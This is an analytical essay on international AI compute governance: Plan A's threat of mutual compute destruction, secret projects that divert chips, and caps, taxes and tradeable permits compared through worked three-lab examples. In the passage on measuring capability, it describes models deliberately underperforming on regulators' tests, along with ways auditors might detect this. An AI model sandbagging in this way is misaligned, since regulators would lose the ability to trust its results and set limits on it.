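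Forethought doubts that either country would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear powers from attacking each other, and the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a cheat, since it would lose its own data centres in return. To stop the cheat from quickly rebuilding, the countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy. A very fast intelligence explosion could finish during a few days of hesitation. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval, but a software error could then destroy much of the world's industry.

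The arrangement also becomes harder with more than two powers. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within China's reach, and the United States would depend on China to destroy them.

Other critics object that the threat is too useful for purposes unrelated to AI. Each government would gain a quick way to cripple the other's economy, and could use it to win a dispute over trade or Taiwan. The side that depended less on AI chips, or expected to recover faster, would have the advantage. By Forethought's figures, China would have more than half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much if both sides had only their stored chips left. So the United States might have less to fear from carrying out the threat, unless its economy depended more heavily on AI.

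A false alarm is another danger. Evidence of a forbidden AI project would probably consist of ambiguous records that experts interpreted differently, whereas radar can detect a missile launch and both sides understand what a launch means.

The same critics point out that Plan A describes how to destroy compute in much more detail than how to settle a disagreement. In the scenario, countries stop a training method when a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. The plan has no court, agreed voting rule or scale of lesser penalties. Before they put their economies at risk, both governments would surely want to know what would happen if one accused the other of cheating. The AI Futures Project replies that publishing AI research and making compute reversible would be an improvement even if governments had to bargain over each case, and that it would welcome a better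 procedure.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty sets out a more detailed procedure. A country accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that did not settle the matter, a council could order an inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. But the council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and would decide by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The council could discipline smaller countries, but the United States and China would still have to settle disputes with each other through bargaining and threats.

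### How large could a secret project be?

A government could also sign the treaty, accept inspections and still run a hidden project. Unlike a country that stays outside, it would keep its access to chips and permits. The Montreal Protocol had a similar problem in 2018, when scientists found that levels of a banned chemical were falling more slowly than they should have been. Air measurements later traced much of the extra pollution to eastern China. Computing leaves no such trace in the atmosphere, so inspectors would have to rely on chip records, power use, intelligence and whistleblowers.

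Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If China prepared for a year before the deal, it could secretly divert an estimated 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence. A discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes that range, with an estimated 80% chance that it contains the true figure. The middle estimate is about 0.5%, or 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A similar figure probably applies to a secret American project, though the research for Plan A has examined that case less.

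At the rate this report assumes for an H100, 1.5 million H100s could complete about 18 training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. That is a lot by today's standards, but it would be 0.5% of the world's compute by the time of the deal. Whether a secret project of this size could overtake everyone else depends on how strictly the deal restricted legal developers and how much of their research the project could use. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that about 38% of overall progress would leak to secret projects if developers published their code and algorithms, compared with 7% under the tightest secrecy.

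The co-author sees around a 20% chance that a secret project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the others to act. A colleague estimates about a 50% chance that the deal breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years. Both figures are judgements. The upper estimate for diverted compute is 14 times the lower one, team members disagreed about secret projects while writing the scenario, and nobody has yet tested how well a government could hide chips from a rival with the right to inspect them.

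## Would trading slow dangerous AI better than a fixed cap or a tax?

Even if every country joined and nobody cheated, a tradeable quota might not be the best way to slow AI. A government could give each developer a fixed quota that it can't sell, or tax every unit of compute. A cap is usually safer than a tax when slightly too much compute could be disastrous. Trading is harder to defend as a way to slow AI, because it moves compute to the developers that get the most out of it. The calculations below are illustrations based on the three-lab market, not results from a published study.

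### Weitzman's test

A regulator that knew exactly what compute was worth to each lab could get the same result with a cap or a tax. A cap of 120 units leads to a permit price of 40, and a tax of 40 a unit leads the labs to use 120 units. Hsu points out in *Prices versus quantities* that both leave the cuts to the labs that can make them most cheaply, so A, B and C use 60, 40 and 20 units either way.

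Suppose a breakthrough makes every unit of compute worth 30 more to each lab after the regulator has set its cap or tax. Under the cap, the labs still use 120 units and the permit price rises to 70. Under the tax, each lab keeps adding compute until another unit is worth only 40, and total use rises to 210.

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) shows when a wrongly set cap does less damage than a wrongly set tax. As use grows, the value of an extra unit falls and the harm from it rises. A cap is better if the harm rises more steeply than the value falls, and a tax is better if it rises less steeply. In the three-lab market, the value of an extra unit falls by a third of a point for each unit the labs add. The table assumes that the 120th unit does 40 points of harm, so both policies were right before the breakthrough.

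| Harm from each extra unit | Best total after the breakthrough | Loss with a cap of 120 | Loss with a tax of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 40 | 210 | 1,350 | 0 |
| Rises by a third of a point per unit | 165 | 675 | 675 |
| Rises by one point per unit | 142.5 | 338 | 3,038 |

In symbols, let v be the slope of the value, h the slope of the harm, and σ² the average squared error in the regulator's estimate of what compute is worth. The expected advantage of a tax over a cap is then

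σ²(v − h) / 2v²

With an error of 30 and the slopes in the last row, this comes to −2,700, which is the difference between the two losses.

Macmillan's *When Quantity Mechanisms Are Preferable to Price Mechanisms*, a textbook diagram, makes the same comparison for fertiliser washing off farms. A regulator that underestimates the cost to farmers of reducing runoff sets too strict a quota or too low a tax. In the diagram, harm rises steeply with the amount of runoff, so the low tax does more damage than the strict quota.

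### If harm jumps at some level

Many people who worry about AI expect little harm up to some level of capability and a great deal beyond it. If everyone knew that 150 units of compute were enough to reach that level, the regulator should set a cap below 150. A tax of 40 would have seemed safe before the breakthrough, but afterwards it would have let the labs reach 210. Weitzman gives a similar example of a military defence that only just neutralises an opponent's attack, and concludes that regulators shouldn't rely on prices in such situations.

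In reality, nobody knows where the threshold is, and this can reverse the answer. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 300 units, and crossing it would cause 8,000 of harm. Each extra unit in that range then adds half a percentage point to the chance of disaster, or 40 of expected harm, so expected harm rises steadily even though the actual harm would come all at once. This is the flat harm in the first row of the table, where the tax is exactly right.

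The case for a tax weakens if the disaster is much bigger or the range of plausible thresholds is narrower. If the disaster would do 800,000 of harm, each unit between 100 and 300 adds 4,000 of expected harm, far more than any unit is worth to the labs. The best policy is then to stay at 100, the bottom of the plausible range, and a cap can do that whatever compute turns out to be worth. If experts were instead confident that the threshold was between 140 and 160, the expected harm from each extra unit would jump from zero to 400 at 140. So a tax looks best to people who expect moderate harm and have little idea where it begins, while those who fear human extinction have good reason to prefer a cap.

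Two of Weitzman's refinements also favour a cap. His basic formula assumes that the cost of cutting back and the harm vary independently. In AI the two probably rise together, because a breakthrough that makes compute more valuable may also make it more dangerous. If the breakthrough in the example raised the harm from 40 to 70 a unit, the best total would still be 120, so the cap would be right and the tax would lose 1,350.

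The comparison also depends on how strongly developers respond to a price, which nobody has measured for compute. If the regulator's estimate of that response is typically off by half, a tax beats a cap only when the harm slope is less than 80% of the value slope. Without that error, the threshold would be 100%.

A tax would work better if the regulator could correct it quickly. Weitzman notes that the choice between a tax and a cap stops mattering if planners can adjust continually and producers respond at once. But a large developer could finish a frontier training run in about two weeks, and the model would still exist if the regulator raised the tax the next month.

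### More capability from the same cap

Weitzman compared a tax with fixed orders to each producer and found that the case for a tax is stronger when there are many producers with unrelated costs, because a tax shifts production towards those that can do it cheaply. Tradeable permits do the same while keeping control of the total. For most goods, that makes trading the better choice, but for dangerous AI, making production more efficient may add to the danger.

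In the three-lab example, equal fixed quotas produce 7,200 of value from 120 units, and trading produces 7,600. If value stands for capability, trading gives the world almost 6% more of what the cap was supposed to hold back. With trading and a cap of K, as long as all three labs use some compute, the total value is

10,000 − (240 − K)² / 6

The regulator has to lower the cap from 120 to about 110 to bring this back to 7,200.

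The size of the correction depends on how the regulator would have set the fixed quotas. If it had divided the 120 units in proportion to each lab's use before the cap, the labs would have had 50, 40 and 30 units, worth 7,500 in total. Trading would add only 100 to that, and lowering the cap to between 117 and 118 units would cancel the gain.

The correction is much larger if the danger comes from the leading lab rather than the industry as a whole. Trading raises A's compute from 40 units to 60. To bring A back to 40 through the total cap alone, the regulator would have to halve the cap from 120 units to 60, which would leave B with 20 units and C with none. But if A had started with more than 60 permits, trading would have slowed it down.

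The highest bidder for compute also may not be the lab that would use it to advance capabilities most. A lab may outbid its rivals because it has millions of paying customers, in which case trading moves compute away from research. Trading could therefore speed up or slow down capability progress if permits covered all compute, but if they covered only capabilities R&D, the highest bidder would more often be the lab that expected to make the most progress.

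Supporters of trading can reply that cheaper compliance makes a tighter cap politically possible. Equal fixed quotas of 40 each cost the labs a total of 2,800 compared with no cap. With trading, the labs could accept a total cap of about 110 for the same cost.

But that cap would only cancel the extra capability. If value and capability are the same, any cap that costs the labs 2,800 leaves the same amount of capability, so trading doesn't improve safety. The reply works only to the extent that labs value compute for purposes other than making AI more capable. If A would use all the units it buys to serve customers, a cap of 110 is a real improvement. Legislators would still have to use the savings to tighten the cap, and nothing obliges them to.

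### Why compute is not like carbon

A carbon market can ignore who buys a permit, but the same amount of compute may be riskier in one very large project than spread over many small ones. One reason is that many improvements in AI algorithms help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). Davidson gives the example, with invented numbers, of a method that makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient.

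The risk from training a powerful model also depends on whether others have already trained similar ones. A commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposed training tax objects that harm from AI developers doesn't grow in proportion to their number, as harm from motorists does. The first company to train a more powerful model than anyone else exposes the world to a large risk, and companies that later train similar models add much less. Instead of a tax, the commenter would require permission for any model near the frontier, because only a handful of companies could train one.

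Suppose each lab runs one project, and a project's risk grows with the square of its compute, so doubling the compute quadruples the risk. The table shows the total risk of the three projects.

| Rule | Compute used by A, B and C | Total compute | Value | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed quotas | 40, 40, 40 | 120 | 7,200 | 4,800 |
| Trading | 60, 40, 20 | 120 | 7,600 | 5,600 |
| Trading, with a cap of 110 | 57, 37, 17 | 110 | 7,183 | 4,833 |
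| Trading, with at most 50 units per project | 50, 45, 25 | 120 | 7,525 | 5,150 |
| Trading, with two permits for each unit above 40 | 44, 40, 32 | 116 | 7,240 | 4,560 |

Trading raises the risk by a sixth without changing total compute. A limit of 50 units per project is simple to explain, and it removes more than half of that increase while giving up less than a fifth of the gain from trading. A could put its other 10 units into a second project, which is harmless if the projects are separate. But if A used one project to produce training data for the other, it would evade the limit, and an auditor would have to trace data and code between the projects to find out.

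The last row uses a trading ratio, which makes a permit worth less compute in a large project than in a small one. It works like Christoph's risk multiplier but depends on project size instead of a safety rating, so it needs less judgement. Compared with equal fixed quotas, it produces slightly more value at slightly lower risk. The Los Angeles smog market used a cruder rule of this kind. It largely barred coastal plants from using inland permits, because the wind carries coastal smog inland.

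*Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's analysis to tradeable permits. It finds that fixed quotas can beat tradeable ones when cutting one source isn't a perfect substitute for cutting another, even if the regulator sets the trading ratios by expected harm. If the harm from each source depends only on that source, either a tax or fixed quotas will do better than tradeable permits.

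The squared-risk example fits that description. The regulator must choose its ratio before it knows what the labs will discover. If a breakthrough then makes every unit worth 60 more to A alone, A pays double for the extra permits and grows from 44 units to 60. A fixed quota would have held A at 40 units. C's smaller project does not make A's larger one safer.

### Better algorithms loosen the cap

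The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty estimates that the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, 120 units next year would do what 360 do now. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that "effective compute" for training, which combines more chips with better software, has recently grown about tenfold a year. On these figures, freezing the compute used for training would slow that growth to about threefold a year if software kept improving at the same rate. Both estimates are at least a year old, and AI systems now do more of the research themselves.

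There is no sign that the improvements will run out soon. Forethought guesses that software could still become between a million and 10¹⁶ times as efficient after AI has automated AI research. That range is very speculative, but even a millionfold gain would make a fixed cap ineffective.

A cap might also slow the improvement of algorithms. In Greenblatt's formula, halving R&D compute while keeping the same researchers cuts software progress to 73% of its previous speed. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume a stronger link. In their model, the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long a person would take, grows in proportion to the growth of compute. If they are right, slowing compute growth would slow AI progress as a whole. But the model rules out an explosion driven by software alone, the danger that worries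 many supporters of pacing.

The opposite worry is that scarcity makes researchers more inventive. The usual evidence is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that matched leading American models at a fraction of the cost while US export rules limited its access to chips. Bornstein and Bedi say the rules "arguably" created a strong incentive for efficiency. They cite DeepSeek's use of mixture of experts, which runs only part of the model for each piece of text, and its way of compressing what the model keeps in memory.

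However, DeepSeek is weak evidence that chip shortages make developers more efficient. Nobody knows what its engineers would have done with more chips, and they would have wanted to save money anyway. Google researchers published a large mixture-of-experts model in 2017, when no export rule limited their chips. Bornstein and Bedi themselves report that Google has cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold, and Google has more compute than almost anyone.

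Scarcity probably directs research towards saving compute, but it also leaves less compute for research, and one case can't show which effect is larger. Davidson's point about scale suggests that the second effect matters, because a developer confined to small runs may never discover a method that helps only in large ones. DeepSeek published its methods, so developers with plenty of chips could use them too. If a cap covered every developer, none could combine those methods with unlimited compute.

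### How to keep the cap tight

The simplest adjustment is to lower the cap on a schedule. If a regulator wants effective compute to double each year and expects algorithmic efficiency to triple each year, it has to cut the cap by a third annually, from 120 units to 80 and then to about 53. This lets developers plan, but the cap would be far too high if algorithms suddenly improved faster.

Lifland and colleagues would have the government measure the capabilities of the best models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the compute rules accordingly. They suggest a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests to make the score harder to game. A developer might train its model to do badly on the tests so that the regulator wouldn't tighten the limit. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks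 and by using AI to search the company's research records.

They also object to a limit that stays at the same percentage throughout, because most of the delay then comes early, while models are still fairly weak. A later delay would be worth more, because the risk is higher and the AI systems available for safety research are better. The objection applies equally to tradeable quotas, and is a reason for a cap that starts loose and tightens as measured capability rises.

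Permits would have to allow for changes to the cap. If a permit covers a fixed number of GPU-hours for several years, the regulator must buy permits back or break a promise to tighten the cap. Fishing regulators avoid this problem by giving out shares of the total catch. Under a compute cap, a developer with a 10% share would have 12 units when the cap was 120 and 8 when it was 80. Saved permits would have to shrink by the same proportion, or developers could use them to avoid the tighter cap.

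Tightening the total is also a poor way to slow one lab if developers can trade. After the breakthrough that makes every unit worth 60 more to A alone, A uses 100 of the 120 units and B uses 20. If the regulator notices the jump in capability and cuts the cap to 90, the permit price rises from 60 to 75, A still uses 85 units, and B drops to five. Each lab loses 15 units, but that is 75% of B's compute and only 15% of A's, even though A made the breakthrough. A limit on A's project would be far more effective.

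A tax needs the same updating. One that rises steeply near the dangerous model size imitates a cap well only while the regulator knows what that size is, and it can fail suddenly when the size changes. Sammet and Wale imagine a tax of $1 trillion, which nobody could afford, on a model of the size they consider dangerous. Then a discovery makes a model half that size just as capable. If the tax is proportional to size, the smaller model would be taxed $500 billion, which is still prohibitive. If the tax rises very steeply near the original size, the smaller model might be taxed only $1 million.

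### What if the deal collapses?

Plan A restrains algorithms while compute grows about 100-fold in three years. Davidson, who wrote Forethought's objection to the plan, calls the extra compute "dry tinder". He calculates that an intelligence explosion would go 25 times as fast if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it broke down in 2040.

More projects would also become able to start such an explosion. Plan A has developers publish new algorithms even when governments forbid their use, so a country that left the deal could adopt all the forbidden ones at once.

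A commenter on Forethought's post doubts these speeds, because some research involves waiting that no amount of compute can shorten. If such waiting took up a tenth of a year-long explosion, making everything else 25 times as fast would shorten the explosion to about seven weeks, rather than the two weeks it would take if the waiting sped up too. That would still leave governments very little time to respond.

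Whether the extra speed matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Davidson accepts that a faster intelligence explosion would be little worse for someone who already expects one to be almost certainly fatal. But a failed Plan A could make things much worse for someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and thinks a shortage of compute would otherwise prevent an explosion. However, the years before the deal broke down would give researchers time to learn how to control AI, which might matter more than the speed of the explosion.

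The AI Futures Project's main reply is its plan for mutual compute destruction, which Davidson doubts either country would carry out. The team also sees a benefit in letting compute grow, because developers with plenty of chips can use safer methods that waste compute, such as having models reason in readable text. Davidson agrees that this benefit is large.

Even so, Davidson leans towards doing the reverse, at least at first, by stopping chip production and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. Governments would find it easier to add compute later than to get rid of an excess. But software leaks to secret projects much more easily than chips do, so Davidson suggests favouring algorithms that work well only at a large scale, which a small secret project couldn't use.

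Under a tradeable quota, developers could build up chips that they could switch to research as soon as the rules ended. How many depends on what the permits count and how long the scheme lasts. A tight cap on new chips allows very little buildup, but a cap on use, or on capabilities R&D, lets developers keep buying. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company under their proposed limit could raise its capabilities compute from 15% of its total to 66% almost immediately after the limit ended.

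The danger is modest over a single year. If the industry's compute doubled during a one-year delay, the explosion would run about 1.6 times as fast as it would have a year earlier, by the same estimate that gives 25 times for Plan A. Lifland and colleagues therefore consider destroying compute less important for a national scheme, which they expect to last about a year, than for an international deal that could last decades.
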